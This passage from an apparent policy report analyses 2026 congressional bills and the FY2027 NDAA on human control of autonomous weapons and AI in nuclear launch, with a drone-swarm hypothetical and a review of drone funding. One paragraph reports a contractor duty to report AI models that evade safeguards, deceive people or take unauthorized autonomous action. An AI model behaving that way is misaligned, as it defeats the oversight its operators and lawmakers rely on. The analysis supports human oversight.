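| Nuclear clause | No AI in carrying out a launch or detonation | The same, plus no AI selection of nuclear targets | No AI that removes a human from critical steps in a president's decision | None |
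| Enforcement | Notice of waivers within 5 days | Certification to Congress 30 days before fielding | End to use of non-compliant weapons | One report after a year |

None of the four bills is a funding ban, and none gives private citizens a right to sue.

### The nuclear clauses

Lieu and Markey's 2023 bill covered only autonomous weapon systems, which was its main loophole. The three Senate bills avoid it with clauses that restrict the use of AI itself. They use the definition of AI in a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people.

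Slotkin's clause would forbid AI in "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". That would rule out automatic retaliation and stop the Air Force from replacing missile crews with AI software. The 2023 bill probably allowed such a replacement, and the policy statement in the NDAA for 2025 only discourages it. AI could still judge whether an attack was under way, rank the president's options and choose targets. Her waiver doesn't apply to this clause.

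Gillibrand's bill would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, even if people fired the missiles. It is less clear whether the ban would cover software that suggests targets to a human planner, because the bill doesn't define "selection". One section of the bill lists nuclear targeting and launch among the AI uses that senior officials may approve, but a later section prohibits them. The prohibition would probably prevail, but Congress should remove the conflict.

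Only Schiff's clause deals with the advice a president receives. It would forbid AI that removes a human from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President", including decisions to start or end nuclear use. The clause restores the word "informing", which negotiators cut from the policy statement in 2024. MeriTalk describes the clause as codifying existing department policy. That fairly describes the promise the administration repeated in May, but Trump's memorandum of 5 June, issued three days before Schiff introduced his bill, appears to have rescinded the 2024 framework, which had similar wording.

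The HALO Act's list of exemptions may undo much of this. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from several sections, including the one that contains the nuclear clause. Early-warning software is not a weapon, so a department lawyer could argue that the clause doesn't cover it. Schiff can't have intended this reading, since it would also exempt surveillance software from the section's privacy limits. It is also unclear whether "removing a human" means removing any person or leaving none. Only the first reading would forbid the Air Force from replacing one of two missile officers with AI.

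The House bill has no nuclear clause. Its general rule would apply to a nuclear launch that involved AI, but a president who gave the order himself would probably satisfy it.

### A drone swarm loses its radio link

Suppose an Army unit sends 20 armed drones to destroy enemy tanks within a ten-kilometer square for one hour. An operator watches their video over a radio link and approves targets, but the drones also carry software that can recognize the enemy's model of tank and attack it without him. After he has approved three tanks, the enemy jams the link, and the drones then find a fourth.

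Under Slotkin's bill, the three approved tanks would remain lawful targets. Whether the fourth would be lawful depends on what "appropriate" supervision means. A critic would say that supervision ended when the radio link was lost. The department would reply that the commander had supervised appropriately for a battlefield with jamming by fixing the area, the time and the type of target. The department would interpret the term first, and few people outside it could challenge its interpretation. The secretary could also settle the matter beforehand with a waiver.

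Gillibrand's bill would make these drones illegal before takeoff. They can choose targets without the operator, which makes them autonomous weapons, and the bill's exceptions don't cover hunting tanks. The Army would need a joint resolution to field them. It could field a version without the target-selection software if the secretary certified it. That version could attack the three approved tanks, but it would have to stop if it couldn't finish within its limits and couldn't ask the operator.

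Schiff's bill is the only one with a rule for uncrewed systems that lose communications. They may not "autonomously select and engage" targets that an operator has not already selected. If an operator had selected three tanks before the drones lost contact, the drones could attack those three but not a fourth.

The Army might still try two arguments. The rule's list of targets includes "specific types of targets", so a lawyer could claim that by selecting this model of tank, the operator had selected every tank of that model. This would defeat the purpose of the rule, and the fourth tank is an individual target that nobody selected. The lawyer could also cite the exemption for urgent defense, which lists "unmanned aircraft systems". Schiff probably meant defense against enemy drones, but the text seems to exempt the drones themselves. The exemption doesn't apply when deaths are foreseeable,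 so it wouldn't cover an attack on crewed tanks, but it could let a swarm defending troops against uncrewed drones keep choosing targets after losing its link.

Under the House bill, the commander's decision to launch the swarm might count as human approval of everything it did afterward. The target check is the bigger obstacle. During the first five years, someone would have to verify "any target" against a second source, which nobody could do for the fourth tank while the link was down. The drones would have to leave it alone, unless the department's procedures defined the target as that model of tank and had someone check it before takeoff. After five years, the attack would probably be lawful.

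Rules that stop drones when they lose contact have a military drawback, because they give the enemy a reason to jam the signal. But an operator who has lost contact can't call off an attack when a bus pulls up beside a targeted tank. Congress would have to decide which risk to accept, and only Gillibrand and Schiff have clearly done so in the text of their bills.

### Support, criticism and prospects

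The bills' supporters have an ally in Vice President JD Vance, who told Air Force Academy graduates in May that humans, not machines, must make "decisions over life and death". In June Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, cited Vance in a letter urging the armed services committees to ensure that service members have the final say over lethal autonomous weapons.

The most detailed criticism is *Human Judgment at Machine Speed*, by Eric Wesley, a retired Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, a defense-technology executive. It addresses the House bill, but its argument applies even more to Gillibrand's. It argues that an exhausted operator with seconds to respond may click "approve" without any real review. Wesley and Poynton would rather have commanders set the area, time, target type and conditions for aborting in advance, which is close to the Army's plan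 for the swarm.

Wesley and Poynton acknowledge that the House bill doesn't require last-second approval, but they worry that the department could turn it into such a rule. Their comparison of the gunner with the algorithms is weak evidence, since a recognition test leaves out smoke, decoys and civilians. They also note that Patriot missile batteries killed three coalition aircrew in 2003, after failures in software, procedures and the operators' trust in the system.

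They still want binding rules, including an absolute ban on autonomous authority to launch nuclear weapons and the strictest human review for weapons that attack people or operate in populated areas. Schiff's bill includes a small version of that review, which would require senior officials to review otherwise exempt air defenses in densely populated areas.

Slotkin's bill had the best early prospects. She told NOTUS (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*) that she expected her text to be in the Senate committee's first draft of the 2027 NDAA, which she saw as a sign of bipartisan agreement. Responsible Statecraft quoted her as calling the limits "reasonable and not overly dictatorial". But the bill the committee approved on 10 June largely follows language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association.

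Slotkin, Gillibrand and Schiff each introduced their bills without a co-sponsor, and the Senate referred all three to its Armed Services Committee. The House bill went to the House Armed Services Committee. None of the four appears to have had its own vote. They will expire when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027, so any part that becomes law this year will almost certainly have to pass as part of the NDAA.

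## The Senate's defense bill for 2027 and the negotiation with the House

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill for fiscal year 2027 by 18 votes to 9, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The bill, S. 4784, would write the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons into law, add several duties that Directive 3000.09 lacks, and forbid using AI for a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It has advanced further than the stand-alone bills from Slotkin, Gillibrand, Schiff and the three House members, which never left committee. But the full Senate has not voted on S. 4784, and in early December negotiators from both chambers were still working on a compromise.

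### What the committee approved

Most of the rules are in two sections of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). Section 1647 covers policy for acquiring autonomous weapons and AI, and section 1653 covers human oversight of the use of force. The department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is the directive's standard. It would also have to design and use its systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase that isn't in the directive.

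According to the Arms Control Association, a system that meets these standards would have to let operators supervise it, intervene, and end an attack. It would also need fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control, and it would have to give them enough data to monitor it. The department would have to keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees weapons testing independently of the services that buy the weapons, would have to ensure that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A central repository would record failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

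The bill would also prohibit the department from using AI or other automation for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", for lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment, or for monitoring and targeting people in the United States. The clause on lethal force would still allow any autonomous weapon that the department considers subject to appropriate human judgment, so it is narrower than the ban described in the headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

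The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI and largely endorses the department's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. According to the committee's summary, the bill also directs the department to build a system for deploying AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) "at scale and speed". It would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

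The instruction to maximize could affect how officials apply the limits. It is a statement of policy, so it would compel little by itself, but unlike the nuclear statement in the NDAA for 2025, it comes with binding duties that lawyers would have to interpret. A Pentagon lawyer arguing for a loose reading of "appropriate" could cite Congress's wish for the widest practicable use. A critic could answer that the same sentence, at least in its sponsors' original version, also calls for "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

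### Coons, Reed and Kelly

Press accounts differ on who should get credit for these provisions. The Small Wars Journal headline was about an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The Arms Control Association concludes that the text largely follows a bill by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and also includes substantial parts of a bill by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

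Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* as S. 4682 on 4 June. Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on 8 June, two days before the committee finished its work. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and Coons is the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee that writes the defense appropriation. The Republican majority accepted their language into the base text, the draft that members then amend.

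Comparing the two bills with the association's list largely settles the question.

| Provision in the committee's bill | Where it came from | Already in Directive 3000.09? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of maximizing uses of autonomy and AI | Coons-Reed | No |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Coons-Reed | Yes |
| Ultimate human responsibility | Kelly | No |
| Supervision and the power to stop an attack | Both | Partly, since trained operators must be able to switch a weapon off |
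| Manual control as a fail-safe | Kelly | No |
| Records of target data and decision logic | Kelly | Only as a general demand that systems be auditable |
| Review before development and before fielding | Coons-Reed | Yes, by more officials |
| Realistic testing | Both | Yes |
| Incident repository | Kelly | No |
| Ban on AI for a nuclear launch decision | Coons-Reed | No |

Coons and Reed supplied the structure of the law, including the review and the prohibitions. Section 1647 has the same heading as the main section of their bill. Kelly supplied most of what would be new for the people who build and operate the weapons. Section 1653 probably draws the most on his bill, since the two cover the same subject.

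The committee did not adopt all of Kelly's proposals. His bill would bar the department from fielding a weapon that can choose targets without human supervision until a team playing the enemy has tried to jam and deceive it and the testing director has certified it. The committee's summary lists testing requirements but no such certification. Kelly also wanted an office under the secretary of defense to prevent civilian harm. S. 4784 has no section creating one, although section 1046 calls for a report on how the department is carrying out its existing instruction on the subject.

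The Coons-Reed ban covers only the "launch" of a nuclear weapon, while the committee's covers "launch or detonation". The added word seems to come from a fourth senator, Slotkin, whose bill pairs the same two words, as does the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). She had hoped her text would become the base of the committee's bill. It did not, but she may have helped to widen the bill's nuclear clause.

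### What "human judgment" would mean

Coons and Reed tried to define the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" by setting two levels. An autonomous weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high.

The bill doesn't specify how much judgment a person must exercise at either risk level. A drone that hunts tanks would clearly be at level 2, but that classification doesn't determine whether an operator must approve each target, watch the drone, or only choose the area before launch. The same review applies to both levels. A future secretary could attach different duties to them, but the bill doesn't require it.

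Kelly's phrase is more specific and describes a human on the loop. He defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law.

Kelly qualified even the power to intervene, which applies "when appropriate given system design", and the design requirements, which apply "to the maximum extent practicable". A designer could therefore argue that a drone built to fly beyond radio range can't be supervised and doesn't need to be. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's versions of these duties without the qualifiers. Whether the final act contains the qualifiers will matter more than the phrase "ultimate human responsibility".

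The two bills differ on the example of the 20 drones that lose their radio link after an operator has approved attacks on three tanks. Schiff's bill would forbid the drones to attack a fourth tank. The Coons-Reed bill is less clear. Its review standards allow a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and the Army had set both. But the bill also requires the department to deploy AI so that operators can still deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended or illegal way. That requirement might rule out the attack, because an operator whose link is jammed can't deactivate the drones.

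Kelly's bill requires fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control when a system is "degraded, jammed, spoofed, or under adversarial attack". The Army might meet this requirement with a backup link or by programming the drones to fly home when they lose contact. If neither were practicable, the bill's qualifiers would probably let the drones attack the fourth tank.

### How the review would change

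Three senior officials must now approve an autonomous weapon at each stage of review. The Coons-Reed bill would replace them with one, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before a weapon is fielded. The under secretary for policy, who takes part in both reviews today, would have no vote.

This would speed up reviews but would also give the decision to the official responsible for developing new technology. The under secretary for policy is more likely to ask how an ally would react to a weapon or whether it could escalate a crisis. A working group would support the reviewers and could still raise such questions.

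In other respects the bill is stricter than the directive. The department would need a first review before building a prototype, whereas today it can experiment with prototypes until formal development begins. Each verification would expire after three years. Weapons already approved or exempted under the directive would also have to go through the new review, as if they had never been deployed, but the bill sets no deadline for this. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would count as verified, so people could still argue, as they can under the directive, over whether a weapon with updated software needs a new review.

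The bill also replaces the deputy secretary's power to waive the whole review for urgent military need with a narrower waiver. The under secretary for research and engineering could suspend the updated legal review required before fielding if the department were deploying the system in a "real-world conflict" or for a compelling national interest. The preliminary legal review would still apply, but lawyers might not check the finished weapon until after soldiers had used it in a war. The bill allows the under secretary to waive the review temporarily "for longer than one year", which as written sets a minimum length, though the senators presumably meant to set a maximum.

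Most of the testing rules restate the directive, including the requirements that testers analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed or expected, and that engineers be able to reprogram a system quickly. Staffing is a bigger concern, because the administration's budget request would cut the testing director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. A legal duty would give the director a reason to ask for more staff, but the NDAA can't fund them.

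Kelly's incident repository may be the most useful new requirement. His bill models it on aviation safety reporting, in which pilots report mistakes so that others can learn from them. The bill would also let operators raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The department would have to record cases in which a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. That would include near misses by targeting software such as Maven, which the directive doesn't cover. The defense committees would receive a classified briefing on trends and risks at least twice a year, so they would learn about failures as well as approvals.

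Section 1634 of S. 4784 would require similar information from companies. It covers contractors that have AI contracts worth at least $100 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years, as well as contractors that use such a company's models. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours about any incident that presents an acute national security risk. The reportable risks include models that evade safeguards, deceive people or take "unauthorized autonomous action". The secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees. The existing reporting laws on Directive 3000.09 don't require anything of suppliers.

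### Exceptions that reach further than the directive's

The Coons-Reed bill would exempt ten categories of systems from its policy, its duties on human judgment and its review. Many of these exemptions, such as those for mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles, match the directive's. Others are broader, and being exempt has greater consequences under the bill than under the directive.

The directive exempts supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks only when they defend staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles. The Coons-Reed exception for such weapons has no such limit, so the Pentagon could use it for a supervised system that guards an empty warehouse or a pipeline. That may be reasonable, since the targets must be equipment, not people, but it continues the widening that Scharre found in the 2023 directive. The bill leaves out the directive's exemption for non-lethal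 weapons such as jammers, so those would need review.

The Phalanx gun is exempt from the senior review today, but the Navy must still test it and design it for appropriate human judgment. Under the Coons-Reed bill, an excepted weapon would also be exempt from the testing rules and the duty to exercise human judgment. The directive could still require both, but only as department policy, which the secretary can change. The ban on lethal force without appropriate judgment would still apply, because the exceptions don't extend to the prohibitions.

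The tenth and most important exception covers any weapon that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary has reviewed it and found it "safer and more reliable" for its purpose than the verified alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary must notify the congressional defense committees, and the exception applies only if none of them objects within 30 days.

The idea behind the Coons-Reed exception is sensible, because requiring an operator could cause more deaths if a machine makes fewer mistakes alone than with a tired operator. Its test is similar to the one in Slotkin's waiver, but the waiver lasts at most a year and the exception has no end date. After one review, the weapon would be exempt from the whole system, including the three-year renewals that might show whether it was still safer.

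The objection procedure is a committee veto, which *INS v. Chadha* rules out. If a court struck down the committees' role, it would have to decide whether the rest of the exception survived. If it did, the secretary might be able to exempt unsupervised weapons just by notifying Congress. Negotiators could avoid the issue by requiring a 30-day wait and leaving Congress to pass a law if it disagreed.

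The Coons-Reed text is also unclear about decision-support software. The review applies to any "artificial intelligence capability", a term the bill doesn't define, which on its face includes Maven and even an office chatbot. But the text exempts "systems that are not weapon systems". If that exception applies to software, Maven is exempt. If it doesn't, one under secretary must verify each of the department's more than 300 AI projects before anyone builds a prototype. The senators are unlikely to have wanted either result. They could have required review only for software that recommends targets, as Gillibrand's bill does.

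### The nuclear clause

The ban on using AI for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon would be the first binding federal law on the subject. The NDAA for 2025 says only that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, while the Coons-Reed text says the secretary "may not" use AI for the decision.

The clause also avoids the loopholes in Lieu and Markey's 2023 bill. It doesn't depend on the definition of an autonomous weapon system, so it would still apply to an automatic launcher whose missiles had been assigned targets in advance. It covers "autonomy" as well as AI, and the Coons-Reed bill defines autonomy to include any capability that makes an action automatic. A launcher triggered by a fixed set of sensors would therefore be illegal even if its software were too simple to count as AI.

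But the clause covers only a decision, and several steps in a nuclear launch come before or after it. If the Air Force replaced its missile crews with software that checked the president's order and launched the missiles, the clause would probably allow the change, because the president would still have made the decision. Slotkin's clause would forbid it. Congress would therefore have a binding rule for the step that presidents are least likely to give up, while the crews' work would be covered only by the 2025 statement, which is a policy and protects human action only in execution.

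The ban also does not cover choosing targets. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee did not adopt Gillibrand's prohibition on using AI for nuclear targeting. Software at STRATCOM could assign a warhead to a city or a command bunker, and officers could approve the plan without meeting any legal standard for how carefully they checked it.

It is less clear whether the Coons-Reed text covers AI used for warning and advice. The text forbids the secretary to use AI "for the decision to initiate the launch", and a strict reader could argue that this includes software that tells the president an attack is under way. On that reading, the clause would outlaw AI in early warning and planning, at least when a launch decision depended on it. The committee almost certainly meant only that AI must not make the decision, since Congress praised AI's potential for securing warning networks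 in the 2025 act. A short definition would remove the doubt. Negotiators could also use it to require that a person check any AI warning before it reaches the president, which neither existing law nor the committee's text does.

The clause would be stronger if it required a person to give the order at the time of the launch. Otherwise, a president could switch on an automatic system during a crisis, with orders to fire if Washington were destroyed, and claim to have made the decision himself in advance. But the machine would determine whether the condition had been met, perhaps on the basis of a false signal.

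### The House bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its bill, H.R. 8800, late on 4 June after heated debates about the Iran war and other subjects, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed its version in July, but the full Senate has not passed S. 4784.

The House bill, H.R. 8800, calls for guidelines on AI decision-support systems. These would require less of the department than the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons, but they concern software whose status is unclear in the Coons-Reed text. A final act could include both the Senate's rules for weapons and the House's guidelines for the software that recommends their targets.

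The House defense bill seems to have left out the amendment Barrett submitted in June. Axios reported that Barrett, Beyer and Jacobs introduced their separate bill on 17 July, which they would have had little reason to do if the defense bill had contained the amendment.

### From the committee to the negotiating table

The Senate never took up S. 4784 on the floor because Democrats objected to its level of defense spending and to the conflict with Iran, the law firm Holland & Knight explains in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The firm does not list autonomy among the objections. The staffs of the two armed services committees still began reconciling the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's bill in September.

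Senators outside the committee have therefore had no chance to amend the autonomy provisions or vote on them. In 2024, when the Senate had not passed a defense bill either, negotiators weakened the House's nuclear clause. Negotiators could now do the same to the Senate's language. Changing "may not" to "should not" in the nuclear clause would turn a ban into advice, and requiring a report on the review process instead of writing it into law would leave the department free to change that process.

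The Democrats won both chambers in the November election and will take control in January 2027. Until then the Republican chairmen, Roger Wicker in the Senate and Mike Rogers in the House, lead the talks with Reed and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the two committees. The four planned to first meet in the second half of November and finish a compromise within a couple of weeks. As of 4 December they had not released one.

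Holland & Knight's list of major unresolved issues includes total spending, Iran, the military's right to repair its own equipment, stock buybacks by defense companies, and the proposal to rename the department the Department of War, but not human control of AI. The negotiators may have little to argue about on that subject, or the provisions may be small enough to trade away for something else. The first, more hopeful explanation is somewhat more likely, because Reed, one of the four negotiators, co-wrote the language and the Republicans accepted it.

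The White House has not publicly indicated that it would veto the bill over autonomy. Holland & Knight reports that the administration strongly opposes provisions on buying ships from foreign shipyards, and that Trump has not signaled what might lead him to use his veto. Smith is not sure that the president would sign a compromise. Even without a public statement from the White House, Pentagon officials who dislike the review could cite Trump's June memorandum, which calls for removing barriers to rapid deployment, in private talks with the negotiators.

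The timing of the NDAA may depend on the defense appropriation. A stopgap law funds the government only through 11 December. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expects the two bills to "get resolved at the same time" because of the size of the budget increase the administration requested, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine: NDAA Conference, DoD Approps Heading For Resolution On Similar Timeline*. Some Democrats would prefer another stopgap into the new year, when they will have the votes to write the spending bill themselves. If the two bills do move together, a dispute over the total budget could delay rules on autonomous weapons that hardly anyone has opposed in public.

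Holland & Knight still considers enactment likely, once the negotiators remove or change the House's more partisan provisions. If they fail, both bills will expire with the 119th Congress in early January, and the committees will have to start again. Reed would then normally be in line to chair the Senate committee. He could put the language back into the next bill, but the department would have kept full control of its directive for perhaps another year.

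## Funding autonomous weapons as a form of policy

The NDAA will not fund any drones, whatever negotiators decide about the Senate's rules on human judgment. Congress funds weapons through appropriations acts and, in 2025, also through a large one-time spending law. It has used both to buy uncrewed and partly autonomous systems while leaving the rules on their use almost entirely to the Department of Defense. In April 2026 the department asked for another $53.6 billion for drones. The appropriations committees of both chambers have objected mainly to the budget procedure the department chose.

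### From Replicator to a $53.6 billion request

In August 2023 the Biden administration announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of uncrewed systems within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, wanted systems cheap enough to lose in battle, to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the Defense Department asked to move $300 million from other programs in fiscal year 2023, received $200 million in the 2024 appropriation and requested $500 million for 2025. Congress then funded the department for all of 2025 with a stopgap law.

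The department released little about what it was buying. The systems it confirmed include the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. An operator normally picks its target, so under Directive 3000.09 it would usually count as semi-autonomous, although the department called Replicator's products "autonomous". Some members of Congress said they had trouble getting information about the program, and Congress funded it without a public answer on whether any of its weapons would choose their own targets.

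Replicator missed its deadline. A former defense official said the department had fielded hundreds of systems, not thousands, by the summer of 2025. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, describes exercises in which software frequently failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. A Pentagon analysis also found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed GPS and communications, so the earlier example of 20 drones losing their radio link is realistic.

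The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a unit under US Special Operations Command, took over the program. The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Task & Purpose. For 2027, the department requested $54.6 billion for it, about 240 times as much. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion was in a separate request that needed its own law.

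Much of the $53.6 billion would not go to autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the sum covers "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* lists logistics and defenses against enemy drones among its five areas of investment. These categories don't separate weapons that select their own targets from remotely piloted drones, so Congress can't tell from them how much it would spend on each.

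The largest sums Congress has enacted came in the reconciliation law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It gave the Defense Department $156.2 billion, including about $1.4 billion for the small-drone industry, nearly $5 billion for uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles, and $145 million for AI to enable one-way attack drones and naval systems.

The table lists requested, proposed and enacted funding separately. A dash means the column does not apply or the sources give no separate figure.

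| Fiscal year | Program | Requested | Proposed in Congress | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Replicator | $300 million, to be moved from other programs | – | No new money |
| 2024 | Replicator | – | – | $200 million |
| 2025 | Replicator | $500 million | – | – |
| 2025 reconciliation law | All defense purposes | – | – | $156.2 billion, including the drone sums above |
| 2026 | DAWG | – | – | $225.9 million |
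| 2027, regular budget | DAWG | $1 billion | $1 billion (House committee); an additional $3 billion (Senate draft) | Nothing as of 4 December 2026 |
| 2027, reconciliation | Drones of all kinds | $53.6 billion | House put off the decision in July | Nothing as of 4 December 2026 |
| 2027, all sources | Drones and counter-drone work | $75 billion, including the two sums above | $6.2 billion in annual funds (Senate draft) | Nothing as of 4 December 2026 |

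The $6.2 billion comes from a draft that Senate appropriators prepared in November. The draft includes the $3 billion for DAWG and another $2 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which develops defenses against drones, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republican majority. It is unclear whether DAWG's $3 billion would be in addition to the $1 billion in the regular request. The House Appropriations Committee says its bill, approved 34 to 27 in June, would give the task force $1.4 billion.

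Even the Senate's figure is about a twelfth of what the department wants for drones and counter-drone work, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same programs. It would still be a very large increase over DAWG's 2026 budget.

### Why the budget procedure matters

The department asked for the $53.6 billion as mandatory spending, which Congress provides outside the annual appropriations acts. The plan depended on budget reconciliation, which lets a Senate majority pass a spending bill without the 60 votes most bills need. According to Breaking Defense (2026), acting comptroller Jules Hurst said the department chose mandatory spending because it would give the department more freedom over when to commit the money, many of the increases were one-time, and technology in programs such as DAWG changes quickly.

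That freedom reduces Congress's control. In an annual act, the appropriations committees set an amount for each program. The department must ask the committees before it moves more than $15 million or 20 percent, whichever is less, into or out of a weapons or research line, under the explanatory statement for the 2026 act, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. Congress wrote no such statement linking each provision of the 2025 reconciliation law to a budget line, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

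Congress gave the missile defense program Golden Dome about $23 billion through reconciliation. Appropriators later complained that the department had not provided complete budget details and said they could not effectively assess the program's resources or oversee its plans. If Congress funded drones the same way, members could have as much trouble finding out which weapons the department was buying.

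Some observers have told Congress that Replicator needed money not tied to a single fiscal year, because this would give it more sources of funding. The Congressional Research Service notes the opposing view, that such money weakens Congress's power of the purse. Both claims are probably true. Congress could give Replicator more sources of funding within the annual appropriations act by letting the Defense Department move money among drone programs and requiring prompt reports on each transfer.

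Reconciliation is also poorly suited to rules on human control. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy, and keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A clause requiring an operator to approve each attack would probably not survive such a challenge.

The appropriators' public objections are mostly about the need for stable funding. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee notes that the department had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the law passed, and that a stopgap funding law does not extend programs funded through reconciliation. The committee's draft would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the annual bill. House appropriators called the administration's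 strategy "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk.

The reconciliation request now has little chance this year. Defense Daily quoted Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, as saying it was "safe to conclude" that there would be no third reconciliation bill. Senate Republicans reportedly passed a resolution on 10 November urging one before the new Congress meets, but Holland & Knight, writing in Legal 500, considers a third bill increasingly unlikely. If the request fails, the department will have much less money for drones, but a larger share of that money will come through annual acts, to which Congress can easily attach conditions.

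### What the 2027 bills ask in return

The Senate majority's summary explains the $6.2 billion as a way to build drone programs into the regular budget and spread them across the services. Its passage on drones mentions no condition on autonomy, human control or testing. The committee's account of its initiatives in the explanatory statement doesn't raise these subjects, though it announces new reporting requirements to get budget details from the department sooner. The House committee's summary describes its money for DAWG and the task force as "transforming" autonomous and counter-drone efforts.

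The absence of a human-control condition from the committee summaries is only weak evidence that the bills lack one. The summaries leave out most general provisions, where appropriators usually put limits on weapons, and some directions to the department are in classified annexes. Still, a committee that had made human control a condition of its drone money would probably have publicized it, given the attention the subject got in 2026.

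Appropriators already attach strict conditions to some defense funding. The House Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) requires the department to vet recipients of funds for training and equipping forces fighting the Islamic State, notify the defense committees 15 days before committing the money, and report on its use every quarter. It also bars the department from spending the money on shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. A similar clause for DAWG could require the department to give notice before it fields a weapon that selects its own targets.

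After their difficulties with Golden Dome, appropriators used the explanatory statement for the 2026 act to direct the department to submit a spending plan within 60 days and a yearly budget volume with an integrated test plan covering flight, ground and cyber tests. They could ask the same of DAWG, whose predecessor had the software failures described above. Such directions lack the force of a clause in the act itself, though the department usually complies with them. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when Congress gives an agency a lump sum, directions in committee reports do not legally bind it.

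### When paying for something counts as approving it

By funding drones year after year, Congress appears to endorse them, and the department could argue that this funding amounts to legal approval. The leading case on whether appropriations count as approval is *Ex parte Endo* (1944). The War Relocation Authority held Mitsuye Endo, a Japanese American who worked for the state of California, in a camp even though the government conceded that she was loyal. The government argued that Congress had ratified such detention by funding the authority.

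The Supreme Court unanimously ordered her release. It accepted that Congress can approve an executive practice by funding it, but required that the appropriation "plainly show a purpose to bestow the precise authority which is claimed". Congress had given the agency a lump sum for its whole program and had not set money aside for detaining loyal citizens, so the appropriation did not authorize their detention.

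By this standard, giving DAWG $3 billion would not mean Congress had approved weapons that attack people without an operator's consent, because the money could be for cargo drones, jammers or remotely piloted aircraft. The $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones is more specific, and by providing it Congress plainly approved developing AI for weapons that destroy themselves on a target. But an operator could still choose the target, so even this funding doesn't settle whether a human must control the attack.

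*Endo* has limited relevance here, however. The government needed legal authority to detain a citizen, but the department doesn't need special permission to field an autonomous weapon, because no federal statute forbids such weapons in general and Congress has given the services broad power to equip their forces. The department therefore has little reason to claim that an appropriation authorized them. That claim would matter more if Congress enacted a limit and then funded a weapon that breached it.

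In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court considered whether Congress repeals a law by funding a project that violates it. The Tennessee Valley Authority had nearly finished the Tellico Dam when biologists discovered the snail darter, a small fish, in the river. The Endangered Species Act forbade federal agencies to destroy the habitat of endangered species. Congress kept funding the dam after it learned of the conflict, and its appropriations committees wrote in their reports that the authority should finish the project. The Court stopped the dam by six votes to three. It held that neither funding a project nor statements in committee reports are enough to repeal a law by implication.

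If the final NDAA for 2027 includes the Senate committee's ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment, and Congress then funds a drone swarm that can't meet that standard, the ban would still apply under *Hill*, even if a committee report praised the swarm. But Congress could create an exception in clear words, as it did in 1979, when a clause in an appropriations act ordered the Tellico Dam completed despite the Endangered Species Act. Supporters of human control would therefore have to check each year's spending bill for phrases such as "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

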